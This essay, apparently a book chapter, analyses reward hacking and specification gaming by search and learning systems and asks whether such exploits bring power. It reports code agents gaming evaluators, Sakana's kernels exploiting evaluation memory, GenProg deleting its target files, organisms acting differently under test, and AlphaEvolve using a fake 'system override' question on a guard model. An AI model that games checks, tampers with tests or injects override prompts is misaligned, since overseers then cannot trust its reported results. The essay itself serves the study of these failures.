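The boat, the twitching swimmers, the blinking platforms and the tone discriminator came from very different set-ups, but in each one the search tried behaviours that its designer had not considered and scored them like any others. A search can try more behaviours than its designer has in mind, and exploits turn up among the ones the designer did not think of.

### Three conditions for finding an exploit

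A search finds an exploit only if three conditions hold:

1. The encoding can express the exploit. An encoding is the form in which a search stores its candidates, such as Thompson's 1,800 bits or the parameters of a network that moves a joystick.
2. Variation or exploration can arrive at the exploit in the time available.
3. The score rewards the exploit more than the behaviour the search would otherwise keep.

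Here is how they apply to one case from each of the four kinds of gap:

| Case | What the encoding could express | How the search could arrive | What the score rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat (flawed score) | Steering anywhere on the map, including the lagoon | Random early steering hits some targets, and each hit brings reward | Points for targets |
| Sims's swimmers (simulated physics) | Small body parts that twitch rapidly | Slightly faster twitching gains slightly more speed | Speed, whatever supplied the energy |
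| *Q\*bert* player (fault in the game) | Any sequence of joystick moves | Random changes to the parameters, in one training run of three | The game's points |
| Thompson's circuit (unmodelled electrical effects) | Loops with no clock | Bit flips and recombination over about 4,100 generations | A difference in average voltage between the two tones |

OpenAI did not describe how its agent came across the lagoon, so that entry is a guess from how such training usually works.

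A search can miss an exploit because the policy cannot express it, because the search is unlikely to reach it, or because it does not raise the score. Maloney and colleagues capped the stroke frequency of their robotic fish, so the policy could no longer produce a fast flutter, although the flutter would still have generated thrust in their simulator. The players in *Seaquest* could have scored more by surfacing for oxygen, but small changes to their parameters seldom produced that behaviour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a software fault held scores below a million, so a search for points would not favour triggering it.

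Whether a search reaches a behavior often depends on whether the score rewards steps toward it. Thompson's search failed with a pass-or-fail score and succeeded with one that rewarded slight improvements. A designer who adds partial credit to help a search find the intended solution may therefore also help it find an exploit.

### What the search does not need

A search can exploit a bug without modeling its designer, knowing that it is in a test, or planning. The clearest evidence is the first phase of Go-Explore, which exploited the treasure room bug with random actions and no neural network. Nothing in that program represented the bug, the researchers or the purpose of the game.

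The designers' surprise is not evidence of a plan either. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, so it is a fact about the experimenter. They also cite a computer science result that the only way to learn the outcome of many programs is to run them, so a person can write every line of a search and its simulator without knowing what the two will produce together.

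The three conditions explain the behaviour in the older cases without the assumption that a trained network represented anything about its test, although in principle one could.

### Reach is not general competence

A wide-ranging search can still produce something that works only under narrow conditions. The *Q\*bert* player's exploit usually failed from a slightly different start, the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved failed on other boards, and some policies for the ANYmal robot made it fall whenever a physics engine replaced the learned simulator.

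A mathematical example shows the same narrowness without any hardware. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n-by-n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy construction uses 2n − 2 tiles. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so a grid of side 36 needs 45 tiles, while the easy construction uses 70.

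Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for every n, but the evaluator scored programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve produced programs that were optimal on all of those. When the researchers ran one of them on every n, it was optimal for some of the other sizes but wasteful for the rest. The score did not include those other sizes, so the search did not select for better performance on them.

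Some exploits are less fragile. Agents that wait for the key in *Montezuma's Revenge* do so even when the emulator randomly repeats their moves. Researchers can change the chip, the starting state or the simulator to test whether an exploit amounts to a more general skill.

### How often it happens

The 2018 collection shows that exploits occur, but it can't show how often. Its organizers picked 32 "greatest hits" from 90 submitted anecdotes, and neither number is a count of the searches run, which a rate would require. The 32 also include cases that are not exploits. Two of the four groups that Lehman and colleagues sort them into are for solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations and solutions that resembled ones in nature.

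Selection can also lead to undercounting. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers had mostly treated such surprises as obstacles, fixing the bug, changing the experiment and telling the story at conferences. Many exploits must have left no written record, so the collection gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often they occur. The Go-Explore figure for the treasure room bug, 51 of 57 runs, is a rate, but it covers only one bug in one game.

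In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a controlled study of when exploits become more likely, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine faulty proxies for the true reward across four simulated tasks. They trained agents on each proxy and measured how the true reward changed as the agents became more capable. Some proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for frequent lane changes. Others used a different measure, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured only part of the area that mattered.

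Pan and colleagues made agents more capable mainly by enlarging the networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. The table gives the number of proxies on which this lowered the true reward, and the number on which behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. They call such a change a phase transition.

| Simulated task | Proxies | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
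| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Response to COVID | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The Atari game *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped them on the ramp, which can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Suppose ten cars each have 3 kilometres to travel and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 120 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds, and the average speed of all ten rises to 27. But if the tenth car is still waiting after ten minutes, the average journey has already taken 150 seconds, compared with 120 if it had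 merged.

Pan and colleagues varied other things that make an agent more capable. In traffic, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In *Riverraid*, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

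"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" calls what it varies "optimization power" and defines it as the range of policies that the agent can effectively search. "Power" here means roughly the reach of the search, not resources or influence. A larger network and finer actions let the agent represent more policies, while longer training gives the search more time to reach them.

The study supports the claim that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, with some reservations. The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so five in nine does not estimate how often this happens with ordinary rewards. Counting one of the five also depends on whose preferences define the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks kept the patient safer but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues treated the patient's expected cost as the true reward. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of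 insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, but many patients would pay extra to be safer.

The study also describes only one software bug, a simulator fault in *Riverraid* that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock ran on. Some agents exploited it when trained on a proxy that rewarded surviving without shooting. Pan and colleagues don't report whether larger networks found the fault more often. On that proxy, larger networks generally flew better and earned more true reward.

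Two other results suggest that exploits can be hard to notice in time. In most tasks the proxy and the true reward remained strongly correlated, even in agents that were exploiting the difference. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector they tried scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50.

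Research since then has moved to language models that write code. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, tested three commercial coding agents. It reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by all three, including Google's Gemini CLI. So exploitation has persisted in systems far more capable than Pan's agents. But commercial agents differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability the way Pan and colleagues did by changing only the size of a network.

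*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of attempts by three frontier models, in five agent configurations, to speed up GPU programs and improve other algorithms. The agents have access to one measure of success, and the researchers also test the code on held-out tasks. Unlike a collection of anecdotes, this comparison makes it possible to count how often the score improves but the code does not.

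### When a language model writes the candidates

AlphaEvolve runs the usual cycle of variation, scoring and selection, but uses a language model to produce the variation. The model receives some of the better programs, along with any advice from the user, and writes modified versions. An evaluator, usually code supplied by the user, runs each version and returns a score. The next round builds on the high-scoring versions.

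Georgiev and colleagues tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. For most of them, the evolved program was itself a search procedure, with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Its score was that of the best construction it found. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates with little compute.

They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One source was what they call a leaky verifier, an evaluator that checks a general requirement at only some points. Suppose that a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the evaluator checks it at every tenth: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

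f(x) = (x − 0.02)(x − 0.08)

passes at every one of those points, yet it is negative everywhere between 0.02 and 0.08. A search that gains from negative values can hide them in such intervals. The simulators that checked for collisions only once per time step had the same weakness.

Much of the work on these problems went into closing gaps like this. One problem is whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at equal distance from it. A search for a counterexample can make distances nearly equal by crowding corners together, since a distant corner is then almost equally far from all of them. To prevent this, Georgiev and colleagues divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. For a polygon one unit across with a shortest side of a thousandth of a unit, this multiplies the error by a million. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch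 each other, they required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube. Otherwise, the search could have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors.

Two further experiments let the evolved programs question other language models. In the first, a program earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden mathematical function. It could spend 1 unit to evaluate the function at a point, or 10 to ask a simple question of a language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. Testing one program took hundreds of calls to the language model, so the researchers used a very cheap one. Some phrasings of the question led the model to write out the formula in its answer, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could get the formula. Restricting the answers to yes or no stopped the leak, but the model often answered wrongly.

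The second experiment was a logic puzzle in which three doors hid $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played three guards: one always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements. Choosing at random earns $70 on average.

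Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules. The questions earned $83 on average, because the cheap language models playing the guards could not reliably work out what a guard would say if asked something else. The evaluator had given a perfect answer a mediocre score, so the search continued. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed, in a note, to "attack the framework of the simulation itself", since the guards were only playing a role. A question that claimed to be a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth earned the full $110.

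Sakana AI, which used a similar method, published results before it noticed the exploit. In February 2025 the company announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard ones. Lange's technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, presented the collected kernels as a verified dataset.

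A Twitter user examined some of the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels and found that they were bogus, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the site Hackster, quotes Sakana AI's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

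The quoted statement doesn't explain the mechanism, but it could have happened in a typical test, which runs a trusted program and the new kernel on the same input, compares the outputs and times the kernel. If the kernel can read memory that still holds the trusted program's output, it can copy that output, pass the test and appear extremely fast. Sakana later published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which says that existing kernel benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their tests. It introduces a new benchmark, robust-kbench, and uses language models to filter out incorrect kernels before they run.

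### What changes when the generator can read code

Reading code mainly affects how a search arrives at an exploit, and it can lead to exploits that random variation would almost never produce. Suppose an exploit needs five particular characters of code, and having only four of them earns nothing. Five characters are 40 bits, so random bits would match them about once in a trillion attempts. A language model that can read the evaluator's code, or that gets enough feedback to infer how it works, might write them on the first attempt.

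The encoding also becomes more expressive. A joystick policy can only move a joystick, whereas a program may be able to read files, use memory or send messages to other models. A program that runs on the same machine as the evaluator may also be able to affect the evaluator. Only the condition on the score is unchanged, since the search still keeps whatever scores well.

An optimizer still doesn't need to know about the test to exploit it, but such knowledge can now play a part. The note about attacking the simulation describes both the test and a plan for getting around it, which no list of random parameter changes could do. Such notes are imperfect evidence of what caused the next edit. In the function game, selection would have kept a successful question whatever the note said, so the leak could have come from trying many phrasings.

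### Ingenuity or poor testing

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind see exploits as ingenious, and as a good sign when the only aim is to develop learning algorithms. They place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as move 37, which surprised experts and was pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. They think that whether such creativity is welcome depends on how well the task is specified, and that there is no objective way to separate welcome solutions from exploits.

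Others treat exploits as ordinary failures of testing. NIST, the US standards agency, says that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming, a problem it considers particularly acute for agents that can write and run code. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three problems, makes mathematicians responsible for designing evaluators whose scores reflect the intended mathematics. On this view, the Sakana episode can be explained by a flaw in a test and the company's decision to announce its results before checking them well enough.

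The testing view is the more useful guide to what to do next, and it fits cases where "ingenuity" is a stretch, such as Go-Explore's random actions. But it can make the remedy sound easier than it is. William Punch's physicists found with their carbon atoms that a patch for one fault may leave the search another to exploit. In Pan's results, average speed was an acceptable score for the traffic task when the networks were small, but the same score stopped being acceptable when they grew. To know whether an evaluator is good enough, testers therefore have to try it against a search at least as capable as the one they intend to run.

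## What each exploit gained in resources, options and influence

A search keeps whatever scores well, so an exploit may not increase power, the ability to achieve many different goals, and each case has to be checked separately. Power can come from resources, which are stocks that can be spent on more than one goal, such as money, fuel or processor time. It can also come from options, the different futures an agent can still bring about, or from influence, which is control over what happens later, including what other agents can do.

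Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on advanced AI, argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek resources, options and influence whatever their ultimate goals. Bostrom's reason, quoted in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Money is a standard example. The points in CoastRunners look different, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the boat could buy anything with them.

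A practical way to test whether an exploit brought power is to imagine handing the controls to a new player who knows how the exploit works but has a goal other than the score. If the new player can use the exploit, or something it has produced, for that goal, then the exploit brought power. If not, it was a pure exploit, which only raises the score. On the pinball table with two faults, resting the ball on the sticky switch is a pure exploit, while the knock that adds free games brings power.

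### Two measures of power

Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there under many different reward functions. Their formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where s is the state and γ is the discount factor, as in the potential-based rule. R is a reward function that gives each state a number, and E is the average over reward functions drawn at random. V\*(s) is the largest discounted total that the agent can collect from s under the reward function drawn.

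The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives it just for being in state s. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ<sup>2</sup>, γ<sup>3</sup> and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Dividing by that sum turns the total into a weighted average reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

The formula assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can give odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say you have the power to win. They therefore add a version for agents with limited skill, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows for each reward function.

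An older measure, empowerment, needs no reward functions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading, in bits. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes a quantity of this kind as measuring the options "available and visible to the organism".

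*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a deterministic world, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. An agent that can reach eight such states has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one that is stuck has none. The paper compares empowerment to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open.

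Empowerment can overrate control that serves no purpose. A panel of twenty lamps, each with its own switch, offers 20 bits of control, while a single switch that opens the front door offers only 1, but the door is more useful to most people. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant which maximizes a person's empowerment can prefer something like the lamps to controls that would let the person attain every goal they might hold.

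Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that an agent needs a minimum level of empowerment to reliably attain many separate goals. An agent with very low empowerment therefore can't have much of this ability, though one with high empowerment may also lack it.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, the value depends on whether that number is odd or even. They concede that counting whole paths instead of end points might help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do count whole paths, but in their simulations of random environments, empowerment and two goal-based scores agreed on the best state only about half the time. Both POWER and empowerment are therefore worth calculating for the boat.

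### The boat in three states

A model with three states, the track, the lagoon and the finish, captures what matters about the boat's position. From the track, the boat can stay, turn into the lagoon or cross the finish. From the lagoon, it can stay or return to the track. It can't leave the finish. Suppose each state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is near 1, so that only the long run matters. The best policy is then to go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. Alternating between two states earns the average of their rewards, which is never more than the higher of the two.

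The expected highest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1). The boat can reach all three states from either the track or the lagoon, so POWER is 3/4 at both. Reaching the finish from the lagoon takes two steps, but this doesn't change the result. At the finish, the boat can reach only one state, so POWER is 1/2.

| State | POWER, γ near 1 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | Empowerment, one step | Empowerment, two steps |
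|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Lagoon | 0.75 | 0.738 | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Finish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With a lower γ, the extra step between the lagoon and the finish reduces the lagoon's POWER to 2/3 + γ(1 + γ)/24, always a little below the track's 3/4. Turner and colleagues prove that two states which can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 and the actual difference is about 0.012. By either measure, a boat that turns off the track into the lagoon gains nothing and may lose a little.

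Circling does keep the boat's options open, since it can still finish later. Finishing lowers the boat's POWER from 3/4 to 1/2, and Turner and colleagues treat power-seeking as a comparison between actions, so in their terms circling seeks more POWER than finishing. But so does going the wrong way round the course or sitting still at the starting line. All of these only preserve options the boat had from the start.

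In a deterministic world with γ near 1, no move can raise POWER, because anything an agent can reach after a move it could already reach before, by making that move. An action "gains" POWER only in the sense that some other action would have lost more. The boat gains POWER in this sense relative to finishing the race, but not relative to ordinary driving.

Keeping options open does not explain the circling either. In the invented race described earlier, a boat that earned 200 points a lap instead of 300 would go to the finish, even though the lagoon would keep just as many options open. The racing boat also reaches the finish as time runs out, so both boats' options end at the same moment. The drop to 1/2 depends on treating the finish as a dead end. If crossing the line opened up new courses, with a way back to the old one, finishing would not reduce the boat's POWER.

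The trained agent may not have been able to use the options it kept. As far as OpenAI reports, it had only one way of playing, whatever the goal. For such an agent, the limited-skill version of POWER is the average reward of the state where it ends up. The rewards for the lagoon and the finish are both random and average 1/2, so always circling and always finishing have equal POWER under this version.

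Judging by the model, a safeguard against gaining power would probably miss the exploit. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, develops a method called attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. He found that agents behaved more cautiously even when those tasks were randomly generated. In the three-state boat example, a penalty of this kind would be almost zero for moving into the lagoon and considerably larger for finishing the race.

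### Judging the other cases

Before the other cases can go into a table, we need to decide whether the score itself counts as an option. In the invented race, a boat in the lagoon can hit from 0 to 12 targets, so it can end with any of 13 scores. If the agent's sensors register the score, it has 3.7 bits of empowerment there. A boat that races past ten targets can end with any of 11 scores, which gives it 3.5 bits. The lagoon gives slightly more empowerment, but only because the agent can produce more different numbers there, much like with the panel of lamps.

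POWER has the same weakness. If the definition of a state includes the score, and every state gets its own random reward, then 900 points and 1,000 points count as different destinations. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines an explicit "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state matter. The table below leaves out the score because it is meant to show what each exploit gained besides score.

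| Exploit | Resources | Options | Influence | Pure exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in the lagoon | None | Same as on the track | Some collisions with other boats | Yes |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Free energy | More places within reach, if they could steer | None reported | Probably not |
| Sims's falling creatures | None; they used up stored energy | Probably fewer after the fall | None reported | Yes |
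| Feldt's brake programs | None | None | None that would work on a real aircraft | Yes |
| *Q\*bert*, blinking platforms | Possibly extra lives | No access to the second level | None | Yes, unless points earn lives |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, middle room | One key lost each time | No progress to the next level | None | Yes |
| Thompson's tone discriminator | None beyond its 100 cells | None | An output that follows the tone | No; it did a useful task |
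| Layzell's evolved radio | An outside signal | None | None over the source of the signal | Nearly |
| AlphaEvolve's override question | None | None | Control over a guard's answers | No |

Free energy is the exploit hardest to reconcile with the claim that the famous exploits brought only score. Energy is a resource in the ordinary sense, and a new player could use the same twitching to reach a particular spot. If a swimmer can steer freely, doubling its speed doubles the distance it can cover in a given time, so it can reach eight times the volume of water. If its sensors distinguish places equally well everywhere, that adds 3 bits of empowerment.

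How much the twitching swimmers gained depends on whether they could steer, which Lehman and colleagues do not say. A creature that can move in only one fixed direction arrives sooner but has hardly more places to choose from. The swimmers had to keep twitching because, as far as anyone reports, they could not save the energy for later. The gain also existed only inside a simulator that miscalculated motion. Within those limits it was usable, and so was the gain of the jumping creatures that a collision error threw into the air.

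The evolved radio is harder to judge. The circuit used something outside itself, and new information can add to an agent's control even if its actions stay the same. Salge and colleagues show that an agent's empowerment can be higher when it can tell which state the world is in. For example, if a lever's effect reverses at random, an agent that can tell which way the lever currently works has 1 bit of control over the outcome, while an agent that can't tell has none.

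Information adds to a system's power only if it can guide a choice, and the radio circuit had no choice to make. The circuit also had no effect on the computers that probably produced the signal. An engineer could perhaps have used it as a crude receiver, but that would have added only to the engineer's power. Similarly, Thompson's discriminator was useful to people in the laboratory, but it could not put itself to any other use.

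In *Q\*bert*, it is unclear whether points win extra lives, as one of the two accounts by Chrabaszcz and his co-authors implies. If they do, the score is partly a resource, since a player with extra lives can take more risks. Otherwise, the points from the blinking platforms have no further use in the game. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's counter restarts after 99,999, so it doesn't keep the full total, and a score of nearly a million rolls it over about nine times.

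The middle room bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* reduces the player's power, because the player gives up a key that could have opened a door and gets points, which don't unlock anything. The loss is temporary, since the key comes back. Waiting for the key does gain the player a resource, but the key's return is probably a feature of the game and not a bug.

AlphaEvolve's override question gave influence over another system, the language model that played the guard. A new player could plausibly reuse the wording to get other information out of the same model. Within the puzzle, a program could use such information only to choose a door, so the influence was real but limited.

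Every high-scoring variant in an evolutionary search shapes the next generation, which could be called influence, but the variant cannot direct that influence towards another end. The Atari search got no extra computing power for scoring a million points, because every training run had the same amount whatever its score.

### Walls and grippers

Some less famous exploits did bring abilities that a new player could use. One comes from *NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives*, or *NERO*, a video game released in 2005 in which robots evolve while a person plays. The game encouraged players to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. Lehman and colleagues report that, during development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. A little-known bug in the game engine made this possible, and the developers removed it.

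Being able to cross walls helps with nearly any goal that requires reaching a particular place. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a walled pen of three by three squares and has five steps, and at each step it can move to a neighbouring square or stay put. It can reach 9 squares, which gives it 3.2 bits of empowerment. If it can also cross the walls without using extra steps, it can reach 61 squares, or 5.9 bits.

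Under the basic POWER formula, learning to wiggle adds no power, because the engine always allowed it and the formula assumes perfect play from the start. The limited-skill version gives a more sensible result. Turner and colleagues describe an agent in a world with five possible end states, two of which it can reach only by choosing one particular action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Learning to reach the three easy end states raises this to 3/4, and learning to reach all five raises it to 5/6. Robots that evolve a way over a wall gain power in this sense, by learning an action that was always available.

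A disabled robot gripper is a similar case. Ecarlat and colleagues searched for ways to make a robot arm move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They used a search method called MAP-Elites, which keeps a large collection of different behaviours instead of a single best one. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushes.

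The search found a way to grasp the box anyway. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, drew the gripper back and swept it quickly across the table, which forced the fingers open around the box. With the box held firmly, the arm could carry it to a broad range of positions. Lehman and colleagues describe this as effectively re-enabling the gripper.

Unlike the boat's training, this search tried to increase the number of places where the box could end up. Each place is an option, so success in the search was also a gain in options. The collection of behaviours makes that gain usable, because someone who wants the box in a certain place can pick the behaviour that puts it there. OpenAI's account of the boat describes only its circling.

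Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers to move a simulated arm to a target point when one round took five times as long as usual. A fault had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved controllers compensated by slowly turning the elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. This restored the arm's ability to reach its targets, though with less control than a working motor would have given it.

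### Crashing the other players

An exploit gave one program influence over its opponents in a 1997 tic-tac-toe tournament. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could output very large coordinates for its moves. It evolved to make an immediate move at a huge distance, which won many games. The other programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

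If a program stores one byte per square and a move lands a million squares away both across and up, the smallest board that includes the move and the starting area takes about a terabyte of memory. Such a move could therefore crash any opponent that stored the whole board this way, however well it played.

The crash gave the network decisive influence over its opponents by reducing their options to zero. In the terms of Salge and colleagues, an agent with zero empowerment is as good as dead. But the crash also ended the match, so the network had no options left either. A new player could use the trick to win or to spoil a tournament, but for very little else. The exploit therefore gave power over others but hardly any power to do other things. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER tends to take it away from others.

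An exploit can change the test itself. GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty software. In one set of experiments, it scored each candidate repair by how closely the output matched target files stored on the computer. Lehman and colleagues report that one candidate deleted those files. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. The files stayed deleted after the candidate's run ended, but this gave the candidate little power, since it raised competitors' scores just as much and missing files would not help with other goals.

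### Organisms that passed a filter

Charles Ofria's digital organisms made the clearest gain in resources. These small programs copy themselves inside a computer, and those that perform certain tasks run faster and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to remove the beneficial ones. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

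Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The system tested mutants on the same inputs every time and deleted those that replicated faster. Some mutants happened to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the system measured no improvement and let them through. Outside the test, they copied themselves faster than before.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p, is caught with the same probability, and gains a benefit proportional to p outside the test. Its expected benefit is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that does a task half the time and has an even chance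 of passing the test. Ofria finally stopped the exploit by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Faster organisms got more processor time, and their descendants took up more of the population. Processor time is a general resource because a program can use it for any computation. The organisms also avoided deletion, which would have left them with no options. They kept these gains because the population ran continuously, without the resets that separate episodes.

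In Ofria's experiment, score and resources were nearly the same thing. He had set the organisms no separate target, and the ones that replicated spread. Evading the filter brought resources because the system rewarded success with processor time. The evolved *Q\*bert* player could not have gained anything comparable, because its game awarded only points.

### Box surfing

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, one exploit brought both options and influence. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Each episode lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the seekers earned 1 point per step while they could see any hider and lost 1 point otherwise, and the hiders'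 reward was the reverse. Neither team got a reward for touching the objects.

After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter.

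An oversight in the environment lets agents surf on boxes. An agent can apply a force to itself whether or not it is standing on the ground, so if it grabs the box underneath it and pushes, the box moves with it. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted that the agents would build forts, but not that they would surf.

Surfing gave the seekers access to places that the walls and locked ramps had closed off, and a new player could use that access for any purpose inside the arena. It also changed the hiders' options, because a shelter no longer protected them. Unlike the crash in tic-tac-toe, surfing left the seekers free to keep acting. The walls and rooms varied between episodes, so surfing could not depend on one fixed layout the way the lagoon circle did.

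The hiders learned to take this resource away by locking every box before building their shelter, since only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. But the hiders' average reward kept falling afterwards, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. The hiders had gained influence over the seekers without gaining score, the opposite of what happened to the boat.

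The gain from surfing was also limited. The boxes did not carry over from one episode to the next, so only a network trained to play hide-and-seek remained. Baker and colleagues tested how well such networks learned other tasks, including memory, navigation and construction. The trained agents did better than untrained ones on many of these, but not drastically better. According to OpenAI's post on the experiment, the agents clearly could move objects precisely when building a shelter, but could not apply that skill in other settings after only a little further training.

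## What the missing gain says about an agent's aims

The boat in the lagoon ended up with no resources, options or influence beyond those it had on the track. It is tempting to conclude that the agent had no interest in power, or even that worries about power-seeking in trained agents are misplaced. The cases support a more modest argument:

1. An agent seeks power when it chooses a state because that state will be useful for further ends.
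2. In a pure exploit, the behaviour earns the score directly, and the agent acquires nothing that it uses later.
3. Pure exploits therefore do not show that an agent seeks power.

### Testing the premises

The definition in the first line depends on the word "because". Turner and colleagues instead say that an action seeks power if it leads to states where the agent has more power, whatever the agent's reasons. By that standard, even a boat that sits still seeks power compared with one that finishes. Turner stresses that the tendency to seek power comes from symmetries in the environment and does not depend on giving agents human motives. This definition suits theorems about optimal policies, but it can't establish what an agent was aiming for, because an agent can meet it by accident.

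To find out whether an agent values a state for its usefulness, a tester would have to vary usefulness and direct reward separately. OpenAI reports no such test for CoastRunners, but a tester could offer the trained agent two lagoons with identical targets, one of which has an extra exit. An agent that valued having more options would tend to choose the lagoon with the extra exit, while one that responded only to points would have no reason to prefer either.

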